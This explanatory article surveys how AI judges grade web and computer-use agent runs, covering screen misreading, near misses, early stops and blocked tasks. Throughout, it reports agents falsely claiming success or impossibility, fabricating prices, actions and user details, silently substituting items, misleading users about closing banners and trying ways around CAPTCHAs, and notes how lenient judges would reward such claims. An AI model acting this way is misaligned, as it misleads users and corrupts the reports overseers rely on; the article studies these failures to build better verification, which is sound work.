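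In many web tasks, the agent's reply is what the user asked for. A screenshot can show that the right fact was on the page, but not that the agent reported it. Lù and colleagues describe a task that asked for the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to a nearby park. The agent found the time but reported that the task was impossible. A GPT-4o judge accepted the run because the travel time was on the screen. The evidence of failure was in the agent's last message, so a judge that saw only screenshots could not have caught it.

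In the kettle run with the misread price, the judge needs both the agent's reply and the product page to detect that the agent gave the user the wrong price.

Withholding the agent's answer from a judge may lead it to reject more of the runs that succeeded. In tests by Rosset and colleagues, with GPT-5.2 as the model in both judges, WebJudge, which doesn't receive the answer, accepted slightly fewer failed runs than the WebVoyager judge but rejected more of the successful ones. The two judges' other inputs also differ, so it's unclear how much of this comes from the missing answer.

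### Keeping the actions, or demanding proof

A compromise is to remove the agent's reasoning but keep its actions and final answer. The judge in OpenWebRL, the live-website training system from the first section, works this way. The OSReward results suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly, by 1.8 points on average. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full text, which makes sense if the goal is the highest overall accuracy. A developer who cares more about avoiding false successes might accept slightly lower accuracy for higher precision, but the published averages do not show whether removing the reasoning improves precision.

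A list of actions is also less objective than it looks, because it records only what the agent tried to do. The entry for a click on "Place order" is the same whether the shop accepted the order or showed an error. The agent's final answer is also still a claim, even without the reasoning behind it.

Other systems keep all the text but change how the judge uses it. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge that selects runs for an agent to imitate reads the agent's reasoning at every step. It must answer questions about side effects, repeated actions and efficiency before it decides whether the run succeeded, which is meant to make it look for problems first. Rosset and colleagues score each run with and without screenshots, so that differences between the two scores can reveal unsupported claims.

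*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as OSReward, goes further and treats every claim of success as something to be proved. It divides evidence into two classes. "Attested" evidence is an observation of the task's actual state, such as a screenshot taken after an action, the contents of a file or a database entry. "Asserted" evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, including its reasoning, its list of actions and its message that the task is complete. A screenshot taken before an action also counts as asserted evidence about that action's result, because it can show only what the agent was about to do.

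The judge turns the task into a list of requirements and looks for evidence on each. It can use the agent's claims to decide where to look, but not as proof that the agent met a requirement. The agent's statement that it ordered the kettle would lead the judge to look for a confirmation page, but the judge would treat the requirement as unproved until it found that page or some other direct sign of the order. The software around the judge also rejects any finding that cites a check the judge never ran.

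This rule also resolves the difficulty with tasks that ask for an answer. The system retrieves the text that the agent submitted, and the judge tests it. The judge can treat the text as proof of what the agent told the user, but has to find separate evidence that it is true.

On recorded runs from OSReward, *VeriCUA* was 87.2% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a judge that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but read the record only once. On the hard set, accuracy was 70.4% and 57.4%, respectively. When the system could also inspect the computer or phone after the run, it rejected about 80% of false completion reports in three test environments. These gains come from the whole system, which also writes its own list of requirements and searches for evidence in several steps, so they do not measure the effect of the evidence rule alone.

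Demanding proof also leaves some runs without a verdict. With access to the machine, the system gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the environment. Developers can leave those runs out of training, which avoids false rewards but also discards some real successes. With only recordings, the judge cannot collect evidence missing from the screenshots and page data. On 23% of the recorded WebArena runs, the search was inconclusive, and the system used the verdict of an ordinary judge that had read the record once.

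## Misreading the screen or seeing what is not there

A judge that disregards everything an agent claims can still be wrong about what happened on the screen. It may never have received the decisive screenshot, or it may have misread it. It may also describe something that appears in no screenshot, or fill a gap in the record with what is usually true. Extra screenshots can supply missing evidence, but they do not correct a judge's misreading of the ones it already has.

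### Evidence the judge never receives

In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row, an energy drink, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the item the user wanted. The judge had no screenshots, so it couldn't check the layout. It accepted the run and wrote that the agent had reached the correct page.

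A judge that receives screenshots may still not get the one it needs to judge the run correctly. Runs in OSReward last up to 100 steps, and the judge sees only the last five screenshots. Sun and colleagues call an error "suppressed" when it occurs partway through a run but leaves no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing message. Rosset and colleagues reduce this risk by selecting screenshots separately for each criterion in the rubric.

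Sometimes no screenshot contains the evidence. In one *CUARewardBench* run, the agent had to compress an image to less than 600 kilobytes in GIMP, an image editor. It succeeded, but the program never displayed the file size, so the judge could not confirm the result. *CUARewardBench* analysed 53 judge errors and found only this one case of the kind.

### Details that judges misread or overlook

An agent in OSReward had to look up Nvidia's beta on Yahoo Finance. Beta measures how strongly a share price moves with the wider market. The agent reached the right page but misread both the number and the period it covered. A judge can catch this mistake only by reading the same small figures correctly.

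*CUARewardBench* (2025) examined 53 errors made by GLM-4.5V-106B, the most accurate single judge it tested, and attributed 16 of them (30%) to misreading the screen. In one case, the agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge accepted the run. Another 19 errors came from faulty reasoning about correctly read screens, and 8 from not knowing how the software worked.

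In the team's remaining category, with nine errors, the judge misunderstood what the agent had done. Such misreadings can produce false rejections as well as false successes. For example, an agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the judge thought it had not confirmed the change and rejected the run.

*CUARewardBench* recommends marking the position of each click on the screenshots and reports that this greatly reduces such errors. Sun and colleagues, however, found that removing their click markers did not hurt accuracy. This is probably because their judges also received a written list of actions, while the judge in *CUARewardBench* had to infer each action by comparing consecutive screenshots.

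Models also misread the state of controls. *See, Think, Act* (2025) reports that agents still have difficulty recognising whether a switch is on or off, because the visual difference is so small. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "visual state misunderstanding" for cases where an agent concludes, for instance, that an item is selected or a dialog is open when the screenshot shows otherwise. Both papers study agents, but judges face the same problem. In the kettle task, a small tick might be the only sign that the agent had chosen Friday delivery.

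Judges can also overlook clearly legible details. In one OSReward spreadsheet task, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data in the same sheet was visibly nonzero.

### Claims that nothing on the screen supports

Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which the user wanted to know the main uses of an image-captioning model and how well it performed. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which reports a 2.8% improvement in CIDEr, a caption-quality score, but gave the improvement as 6.2% in its answer. Their Universal Verifier caught the error, which they think even people would be likely to miss. If a judge had accepted the wrong figure and repeated it in its explanation, the explanation would also have included a figure that appeared in no screenshot.

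The verifier sorts the agent's claims into five categories by comparing them with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent writes.

| Category | Relation between claim and evidence | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The screenshots show the opposite | Failure | The agent reports that a business has no booking system, but its booking calendar is visible |
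| Fabrication | Nothing supports the claim | Failure | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot |
| Omission | The agent did not view everything it needed | Failure | The agent names the best ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions |
| Supported inference from absence | No page shows the thing, and it is not commonly known to exist | Success | The agent finds no way to book online and reports that there is none |
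| Visual confirmation without explicit statement | The agent leaves out a justification that the images provide | Success | The user wants female cardiologists, and photos confirm that the agent's list is correct |

The 6.2% figure is a contradiction because the agent had opened a page with the correct number. If it had never opened such a page, the same claim would have been a fabrication.

The line between an omission and a supported inference is less clear, because it depends on what is "commonly known to exist". A judge needs background knowledge to recognise missing evidence. For example, the verifier can detect that the agent never checked the conference's second division only if its background knowledge includes that division. But a judge must not use this knowledge as a substitute for the evidence.

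Human annotators can also miss that an agent's claims aren't supported by its screenshots. In one of Rosset and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find UPS Access Points, where people collect and drop off parcels. It identified the locations and listed their services. A human annotator gave the agent credit because the services sounded normal for UPS. After reading the verifier's reasoning and checking the screenshots again, the annotator realised that none of the services appeared in them. The annotator described the mistake as filling gaps with "likely true" background knowledge.

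Several model judges wrongly accepted an OSReward run in which the agent presented a documentary as recently popular. The screen showed that the film dated from 2017, and nothing in the record supported the claim about its popularity.

A judge that rejects every unsupported statement would be too strict for many purposes. During development, the Universal Verifier marked runs as failures over minor points, such as an agent assuming without checking that most courses on Coursera, an online learning site, can be audited for free. Its designer responded with a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Sun and colleagues' stricter rule on unverified answers could still fail such a run, so two judges that both read the screen correctly can grade the same inference differently.

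It is unclear how often judges invent evidence. The error categories in OSReward and *CUARewardBench* do not separate invention from other mistakes. For agents, the Universal Verifier counted 0.8 to 1.1 hallucination errors per run by Fara-7B and 0.4 to 0.5 per run by a GPT-5 agent across three benchmarks. These counts cover false claims about actions as well as facts, and may include the verifier's own mistakes.

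### Page text or a screenshot

One way to avoid misreading an image is to give the judge the page as text, in the form of an accessibility tree. The tree contains the exact digits of a price and usually records whether a box is ticked, but it doesn't show what a product looks like and may lose the page's layout. In 2025, Lù and colleagues compared screenshots with accessibility trees, using a judge based on GPT-4o mini, now an old model. They changed only the format of the final page and always gave the judge the agent's reasoning and actions.

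| Final page | Precision | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 19% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 18% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 27% of the runs succeeded, as in the benchmark as a whole. If so, page text made the judge more likely to accept both successful and failed runs. With text alone, it recognised the most successes, but it also accepted slightly more failures than with no page.

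Tests with three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL, only partly confirm this pattern. All three accepted three to five points more of the successful runs with text than with a screenshot. Their precision differed by less than two points between the formats, and GPT-4o was more precise with text. Even on VisualWebArena, where the tasks depend on images, replacing the text with a screenshot improved precision only for Claude. These models may have been too weak at reading images to benefit from screenshots, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format suits a current judge.

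Text and image can also disagree, for instance when the page's code contains an element that the user can't see. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) presents 735 tests built around such conflicts. The tests show whether an agent's belief about the screen comes from the pixels, the page's structure or the agent's prior expectations. A similar test for judges would help distinguish a misread image from a gap that the judge filled with an assumption.

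### Perception failures are harder to catch than planning failures

Sun and colleagues labelled each failed run with the kinds of error the agent made. In a planning or reasoning error, the agent reads the screen correctly but chooses a bad course of action, such as stopping too early. In an action error, it chooses the right step but clicks the wrong spot or presses the wrong key. In a perception error, it misreads text, detects a button that isn't there or misses an error message.

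On the hard set, judges caught planning errors most often, action errors less often, and perception errors least often. Sun and colleagues explain that a judge can see planning errors in the agent's own text but must read the screen to catch the other two. The rates are hard to compare because a single run can contain several kinds of error and the researchers chose these runs for their difficulty.

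Windows runs were the hardest to judge and phone runs the easiest. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but screen resolution and run length may both contribute. The Windows screens had resolutions from 2K to 4K, so text may become hard to read if software shrinks the image for the judge. Desktop runs can also last 100 steps, compared with around a dozen on a phone, so the last five screenshots cover a much smaller share of the run.

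Longer reasoning helps judges only slightly. When Sun and colleagues let judges reason for longer, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for the weakest model they tested, Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

More recent models have a similar limitation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with errors on text.

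Models misread ordinary images less often than these questions suggest, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. But each question was simpler than a judge's task, which can involve several crowded screenshots and a long history of actions.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Some misreadings are random, so a second reading of the same screenshot may be correct. Others are systematic and recur whenever the same layout appears. Repeating the judgment can help tell them apart.

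When Sun and colleagues reran judges, 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped but overall accuracy barely changed, so the reruns must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced. With a flip rate of 8%, a rerun would correct about four errors per 100 runs and add about four new ones. A judge that is wrong on 15 runs out of 100 would then repeat about 11 of those errors. This rough estimate covers errors of every kind, not only misreadings.

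The WebVoyager judge's error rates were also stable when Rosset and colleagues applied it three times to the Online-Mind2Web runs. Its false acceptance rate had a standard deviation of about one point, although it may have accepted different failed runs each time.

General vision tests also suggest that many misreadings are systematic. Kelly and colleagues' test groups questions into families of four close variants. Under the strictest score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models passed 85.8% of families on average. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, they would pass only about 61%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families.

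Different models also tend to fail on the same images. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, contains 2,876 items, and all eight models in an early comparison failed the same 16% of them in each of three runs. That share may have fallen when GPT-6 Astra was added later, since it came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, though it was behind Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers by 24 models into eleven causes. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. These causes are broad, such as missing a decisive visual cue, so two models that failed for the same cause may still have misread the image differently.

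OSReward reports more direct evidence of shared errors. The best judges' verdicts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges that were each 90% accurate and made unrelated errors would score about 0.64, so the judges share some errors. Choosing judges from different developers barely helps, since average agreement across all 27 models was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 between families.

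At least one judge was right on 99% of runs. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the pool included both strict judges and judges that accepted almost everything, so one was likely to be right whatever the outcome.

Repeated judging helps when errors are random, but it can make systematic errors more frequent. Suppose a judge misreads the kettle's price of $43.99 as $34.99 one time in ten. A majority vote over three independent readings would reduce the error rate to about 3%. But if the shop prints an old price in large type beside the current one, and the judge picks the wrong price nine times in ten, the same vote would raise the error rate to about 97%. An agent in training would then earn a reward almost every time it bought an over-budget kettle from that shop.

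## Wrong items, unmet conditions and runs that stop early

A judge can read every screenshot correctly and still accept a failed run. This can happen when a task has several conditions and the agent meets all but one, or when the agent does everything except the last step. Most of the record is then evidence of success, and the judge has to notice the one condition or step that is missing.

### One missed condition among several

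The kettle task has five conditions, and three of the four failed runs described earlier miss exactly one of them. (In the fourth, the kettle is out of stock, which makes it a blocked task.)

| Condition | Run that stops at the cart | Run that buys the small kettle | Run that misreads the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Met | Met | Met |
| 1.7 litres | Met | **Missed** (1.5 litres) | Met |
| Under $40 | Met | Met | **Missed** ($43.99) |
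| Delivery by Friday | Met | Met | Met |
| Order placed | **Missed** | Met | Met |

When an agent picks a kettle that visibly meets four conditions but is too small, a judge that gives one overall verdict weighs the four successes against the one failure, and may never check the capacity. Requiring a separate verdict on each condition makes the judge check it, and prevents the right colour from offsetting the wrong size.

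Near misses make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. An agent that meets each of the five conditions half the time, independently of the others, completes 3% of its tasks, and about 16% of its failures miss just one condition. If it meets each condition 90% of the time, it completes 59% of its tasks, and 80% of its failures miss just one.

The used Porsche 911 run mentioned earlier is a typical near miss, because the agent set the filters and sort order correctly and went wrong only in its final choice. The annotator who first trusted the run told Rosset and colleagues that a workflow "can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step."

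In another of their runs, the user wanted weekly house cleaning. The agent selected a "weekly" filter on one platform but recommended a provider it had found elsewhere, and nothing in the record confirmed that this provider offered weekly visits. The judge needed to check the weekly condition against the recommended provider, because checking only whether the agent had applied the condition would have missed the problem.

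In two OSReward cases, the agent got one part of the task right and another wrong. The 2017 documentary was the right kind of item, and only the claim that it was recently popular was false. In a drawing task, the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image into a LibreCAD document but then saved the file successfully. Sun and colleagues note that the successful save hid the earlier errors, so a visibly wrong drawing could pass as finished work.

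Separate verdicts make a judge stricter, but they also lead it to reject some successful runs. Suppose a task has five conditions, and the judge wrongly passes a missed condition 10% of the time and wrongly fails a met condition 3% of the time. If it accepts a run only when all five conditions pass, it accepts about 9% of the runs that miss one condition and rejects about 14% of the runs that succeed. The share of successful runs it rejects grows with every condition added to the list.

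### Adding up partial credit

The benefit of separate verdicts also depends on how the developer combines them. The Universal Verifier assigns points to each criterion in its rubric and reports the share earned as a "process" score. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 80% as a success in their tests. If all five kettle conditions carried equal weight, each of the three runs in the table would score exactly 80% and pass.

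An agent can also earn points for work that follows from a mistake. One task was to list the members of Nsync and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not on the next criterion, which was to report the net worth of the member it had identified. This is a fair way to locate an agent's errors, but the user still gets the wrong person's net worth.

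For this reason, the verifier also gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the share of runs that passed was 8 to 24 percentage points higher on process than on outcome. Near misses explain only part of this gap, because an agent that worked correctly until the website blocked it also gets full credit for process. The simplest safeguard in training is to reward a run only if it meets every criterion, as Bai and colleagues' system does.

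### WebJudge's key points

WebJudge uses a list of conditions but still gives a single verdict. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, describe three steps:

1. A model reads the task alone and lists its "key points", the requirements that the user stated. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Screenshots that score at least 3 go on to the next step.
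3. A model receives the task, the key points, the agent's actions and the selected screenshots, and answers "success" or "failure".

For the kettle, the first step should produce all five conditions. The final prompt tells the judge to check every key point but doesn't make it write down a verdict on each one, so the judge can still accept the small kettle without checking its capacity.

With GPT-4o as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with human verdicts on 83.6% of runs. A judge that saw only the final screenshot agreed on 79.4%, and the WebVoyager judge on 73.9%. These judges also receive different screenshots and text, so the comparison doesn't show how much the key points contributed.

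The prompts emphasize filters, probably because agents often get them wrong. Xue and colleagues analysed the failures of Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, and found that 57.7% involved a wrong or missing filter or sort order. Operator often overlooked limits on numbers and dates or entered the wrong range. Navigation errors made up another 19.6%, so at most 23% of its failures came from skipped final steps.

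WebJudge's rules on filters are strict. If the user wants something between $1,500 and $2,500 and the agent filters for $2,000 to $2,500, the run fails. It also fails if the user asks for exactly two beds and the agent selects "2+". If the task includes a word such as "cheapest" or "newest", the agent must use the site's sort function. One version of the prompt makes an exception when the page already shows every available item.

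This strictness makes sense for some tasks, such as finding the cheapest flat. An agent that searches too narrow a range may never see the right one, and unless it sorts the results by price, a judge can hardly confirm that nothing cheaper exists. But if the user wants any flat in the range, one at $2,200 meets the request whichever filter the agent used. When a judge rejects a run that reached the goal by an unexpected route, Sun and colleagues count this as a judge's error, which they call "strict on path".

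Following the rules can also lead a judge to accept a failed run. In the Porsche run, the agent used the right filters and sort order, so a judge that checked only those would have found nothing wrong. Correct filters are evidence that an agent searched properly, but a judge still has to compare the chosen item with the others on the list.

### One judge with two error profiles

WebJudge appears to have been much stricter in Xue and colleagues' test than in Rosset and colleagues' later test on the same benchmark. With o4-mini as its model, it agreed with Xue and colleagues' annotators on 85.7% of runs and gave all six agents slightly lower success rates than they did. Those figures imply that it accepted about 9% of failed runs and rejected about 23% of successful ones. In Rosset and colleagues' test, it accepted 40% of failed runs and rejected 12% of successful ones.

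The two studies tested different agents, and Rosset and colleagues tested only Fara-7B. Their annotators also read the Universal Verifier's reasoning before giving final labels. Xue and colleagues' annotators worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots, almost the same evidence that WebJudge uses. Rosset and colleagues' annotators could also see the agent's final reply, so a run that reached the right page but told the user something false, or nothing at all, could succeed by one team's labels and fail by the other's.

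### Runs that stop before the last step

An early stop is a near miss in which the agent doesn't take the final action, so a missing confirmation may be the only evidence of failure.

Early stops are probably the most important group of judge errors. In OSReward, two thirds of the wrong verdicts came from accepting runs that stopped short of the goal, and the share was at least 48% for every judge. That category also includes runs that skipped a step in the middle, so not all of these errors are early stops.

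Several kinds of early stop recur in the sources:

- **The missing last click.** The cereal left in the cart in AgentRewardBench, mentioned earlier, is an example.
- **The unsent form.** Xue and colleagues list failing to click "Submit" after filling out a form as a typical agent failure. The last screenshot can show every field filled in correctly, so it looks almost the same as one taken a moment before a successful submission.
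- **The unapplied filter.** An agent selects an option but never confirms it, and the list of results stays the same.
- **The undelivered answer.** One of Rosset and colleagues' tasks asked for a list of neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn from the website of the MTA, New York's transit authority. The agent found the right page and extracted the names of the maps, but its final answer didn't include them. An annotator at first gave the run too much credit and later described the lesson as distinguishing "found the info" from "delivered the info".

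A judge can guard against the first three by requiring visible confirmation, such as an order number or a message that the form has gone through. To assess the Brooklyn run, a judge needs the agent's reply, which WebJudge doesn't receive. OSReward's prompt includes an explicit rule that if the user asks for an answer, the run succeeds only if the agent gives it at the end.

Requiring confirmation also causes errors, because some software saves changes without displaying a message. Sun and colleagues call it "ambiguous completion" when a judge rejects a successful run because the final screen doesn't confirm the result.

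Published error rates may understate how often judges accept failed runs that the agent chose to end. Rosset and colleagues found that 707 of the 1,302 runs in AgentRewardBench had exceeded the step limit, and only 6% of those succeeded. The agent ended the other 595 runs itself, and 283 of them failed. The most precise judge in the original study accepted about 128 failed runs, or 14% of all failures. If the agent had ended all 128 of those runs, the judge accepted about 45% of the failures in that group.

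The actual figure is probably between 14% and 45%, since a run that the step limit cuts off usually lacks a closing claim of success. The higher end matters for training because systems such as OpenWebRL apply the judge only to runs that the agent ended.

### When stopping before payment is correct

An agent should sometimes stop early. Rosset and colleagues define a "critical point" as the boundary of a transaction, beyond which the agent needs the user's permission. An agent that stops there succeeds if it has no permission to continue and fails if the user explicitly allowed it to go on. An agent that crosses the boundary without permission also fails.

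An instruction to buy something doesn't necessarily count as permission to complete the purchase. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and "then buy it on Amazon". The rubric required the judge to check that the agent had taken the purchase up to the critical point "but not beyond" it. By this standard, an agent that took the kettle to the last page of checkout and asked the user to confirm payment would succeed. The original cart run would still fail, because the agent reported that it had completed the task.

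AgentRewardBench's experts counted the cereal left in the cart as a failure, so two benchmarks could label very similar behaviour in opposite ways. The correct label depends on whether the agent had permission to pay. Screenshots don't show this, so developers need to state it in the task or in the judge's instructions.

### Where success ends

Human definitions of success differ on other points too. Rosset and colleagues focus on the user's "primary intent". If a user asks for a restaurant booking through Resy, the researchers assume that a booking through OpenTable is acceptable unless the user has said otherwise. They also accept rounding $5.95 to $6. Sun and colleagues, as described earlier, are stricter about correct answers that the agent did not verify.

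Rosset and colleagues' definition, otherwise the more lenient of the two, is stricter about side effects, which are changes that the user didn't request. It fails an agent that buys an unrequested warranty along with the right product. In one of their runs, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the verifier flagged the run because the agent had also put the sensor in the cart. Sun and colleagues judge side effects separately from success. They give successful runs an additional score for "alignment", meaning how closely the actions kept to what the user wanted, and 59 of 439 scored runs lost half a point for small or temporary departures.

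| What the agent does | WebJudge | Universal Verifier | OSReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a suitable item by keyword search without using the filters | Usually rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Gives a correct answer from memory | Does not see the answer | Usually rejects, but forgives minor points | Rejects |
| Finds the answer but does not report it | Does not see the answer | Rejects | Rejects |
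| Completes the task but leaves an unrequested item in the cart | Has no specific rule | Rejects | Accepts, with a low alignment score |

The table shows what each set of rules requires, and the models don't always follow them.

The disagreement over answers from memory comes from different purposes. A user who receives the correct opening hours may not care where the agent found them. But rewarding an answer from memory in training also rewards the agent for not looking the hours up, and its answer will be wrong when they change. Sun and colleagues' rule is therefore safer for facts on live websites. For side effects, Rosset and colleagues' rule is safer, since a reward based only on OSReward's success verdict would not discourage the agent from leaving items in the cart.

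### Criteria that nobody asked for

Lists of conditions can also be wrong. When Rosset and colleagues had a model write rubrics, it often added "phantom criteria", requirements that were neither in the task nor necessary to complete it. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also awarded points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. One run earned 5 of 9 points under this rubric and failed. Under a revised rubric without these three criteria, the same run earned 5 of 6 and passed.

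Phantom criteria don't explain every such reversal. In a second example, the agent had to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta and the closest coffee shop. The early rubric gave the run 2 points out of 8 and included two invented criteria, for the total price and the hotel's street address. Without those, the score would have been 2 out of 4, still a failure. The revised rubric gave the run 9 out of 9, mainly because it credited the agent with finding the right hotel, for which the early version had given no points.

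WebJudge's prompt contains a similar tension. It tells the model not to add unstated elements to the key points, but also to turn "cheapest" into a requirement to use the sort function. A user who asks for the cheapest kettle hasn't mentioned sorting. The developers wrote this extra requirement into the prompt themselves, so it applies to every task that contains a word like "cheapest".

Invented criteria mostly cause false rejections, but a poorly written criterion can cause false successes. Some rubrics tested a quantity related to the one the user wanted, such as the number of remote job postings instead of the number of people who work remotely. An agent could meet that criterion and still give the user the wrong figure. Rosset and colleagues used an AI research agent to improve the verifier, and it added a rule that criteria must test the exact concept in the task.

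A rubric can also lack a category for the failure that matters. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chat agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or with confirming an order, such as the agent failing to place an order after the customer said "confirm". It filed 113 of these notes under brand voice.

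All 220 conversations passed the automatic quality check because, Zhang and colleagues found, it did not use the judge's scores and covered only technical failures and a few fixed rules. The missing category was therefore not the direct cause. If the company had connected the check to the scores, a low score for brand voice could have stopped some of these conversations, but it would have directed developers to the agent's tone when the actual problem was an order that the agent never placed.

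## Blocked, impossible and outdated tasks

In the fourth kettle run, the kettle is out of stock at checkout, so the agent can't complete the order there. It can tell the user, buy something else, or falsely claim that the order went through. A judge that checks only whether the user got the kettle gives an honest report the same reward as a careless failure. If the judge accepts the false claim, the agent gets a higher reward for it than for an honest report.

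### How live sites stop an agent

A task can become impossible when a shop sells out or a business closes. A page may require a login that the agent doesn't have, or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated software. Some sites serve different versions in different regions, so a task may be possible only from certain networks. Prices and layouts also change between when a developer writes a task and when an agent attempts it. For example, a request for a kettle under $40 becomes impossible if the only suitable one rises from $38 to $42.

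Obstacles like these can cause a large share of failures. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed runs by versions of their OpenWebRL agent on Online-Mind2Web and attributed 51 to access or environment problems, including CAPTCHAs, access restrictions and pages that did not load. In those 51 runs, the agent had usually followed a reasonable strategy. None of the 100 runs used the commercial browser service that the team used for its official scores, which solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable, so the share depends partly on the browser service.

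Whether an agent can reach a site also depends on location. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a vision-based agent on 100 live tasks, but the researchers' network could not reach the site for 16 of them. Lù and colleagues had to replace the search engine where one benchmark's tasks started, because it blocked automated browsers and made the tasks impossible.

### Separate scores for the work and the result

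Such cases are a major reason Rosset and colleagues separated the Universal Verifier's process score from its outcome verdict. To set the process score, the judge has to decide whether the agent could have avoided a failure.

| Outside the agent's control (no process penalty) | Within the agent's control (process penalty) |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs, and login walls when the agent has no credentials | Choosing the wrong product, place or person |
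| A discontinued product or closed business | Reasoning wrongly about the task |
| An item out of stock, or no reservations on the requested date | Inventing information or claiming success without evidence |
| No search results that meet every condition | Giving up after a single failed attempt |
| | Skipping required steps or ignoring available filters |

Applied to the out-of-stock kettle, these rules separate five possible responses:

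| What the agent does | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the kettle is out of stock and stops | Full credit | Failure |
| Finds a kettle at another shop that meets all five conditions, and orders it with permission | Full credit | Success |
| Buys the 1.5-litre model without mentioning the change | Loses points | Failure |
| Tells the user that the order has gone through | Loses points | Failure |
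| Reports that the kettle is out of stock when only the red version has sold out | Loses points | Failure |

The two scores disagree only about the honest report. The user still has no kettle, but the agent did nothing wrong.

The rules are less clear about how hard an agent must try. Rosset and colleagues give full process credit for a blocked task only if the agent clearly reported the obstacle and did not attempt an alternative, but they also penalise giving up after one failed attempt. The kettle request doesn't name a shop, so most users would want the agent to look elsewhere. An agent that tries three other shops before reporting failure seems to deserve at least as much credit as one that stops at the first. If the user names a shop, the verifier can still accept a correct result from another source, but it counts switching without telling the user as an error.

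People also find process harder to judge than outcome. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, Rosset and colleagues' two annotators agreed on process for 72.8% of tasks, compared with 79.6% for their first verdicts on outcome. The Universal Verifier accepted 20% of the runs that annotators considered process failures and 8% of those they considered outcome failures. A developer who uses the process score to reward honest reports therefore gets a noisier reward.

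### Rewarding invention or surrender

A judge can wrongly accept an invented or substitute result when a task was blocked, or a report of failure when the task was possible.

The invented kettle order is an example of the first error. Rosset and colleagues list two related faults. An agent commits an "unauthorized substitution" when it silently swaps an unavailable item for a similar one, and an "action fabrication" when it claims an action that nothing in the record shows was possible. They also count made-up user details as action fabrication. An agent that invents a phone number to get past a booking form may reach a real confirmation page, so a judge that looks only for confirmation would accept the run.

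Agents also differ in how they respond to obstacles. *BrowserArena*, a platform that compares agents on tasks submitted by users, identifies CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners as two of three recurring causes of failure. OpenAI's o4-mini tried a wider variety of ways around CAPTCHAs than other models, while DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about whether it had closed a banner. A judge that relies on the agent's account would reward these misleading reports. A reward based only on results could also favour getting around CAPTCHAs, even though site owners use them to block automated software.

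The judge made the second error in the Pittsburgh driving-time run described earlier, which it accepted even though the agent ended by falsely reporting that the task was impossible. The judge wrote that "all actions were confined to the task of finding the travel time." The run shows that an agent can earn a reward for giving up, but it doesn't show that a false claim of impossibility can persuade a judge, because this judge had apparently overlooked the agent's final action.

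Some instructions make an honest report of failure a correct answer. One of Rosset and colleagues' tasks asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on particular dates, and told the agent to say so if there were no flights. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 4 for reporting the seat price, which counted only if there were flights. Direct flights did exist, and the agent earned 10 of the 13 points, or 77%, just below the 80% needed for a process success.

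The same rubric could also reward an agent for wrongly giving up. Suppose the agent had searched the wrong dates, found no flights and reported that none existed. If the judge missed the mistake, the price criterion would no longer count and the agent would score 9 out of 9. The verifier checks the condition against screenshots, but those would show no flights. To catch the error, the judge would have to notice the wrong dates in the search form.

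Sun and colleagues removed both blocked runs and unanswerable instructions from OSReward, so its error rates are of little use for measuring either problem. AgentRewardBench includes 21 tasks from a category of infeasible office requests, but Lù and colleagues combine them with other tasks when reporting precision.

### What an honest report should earn

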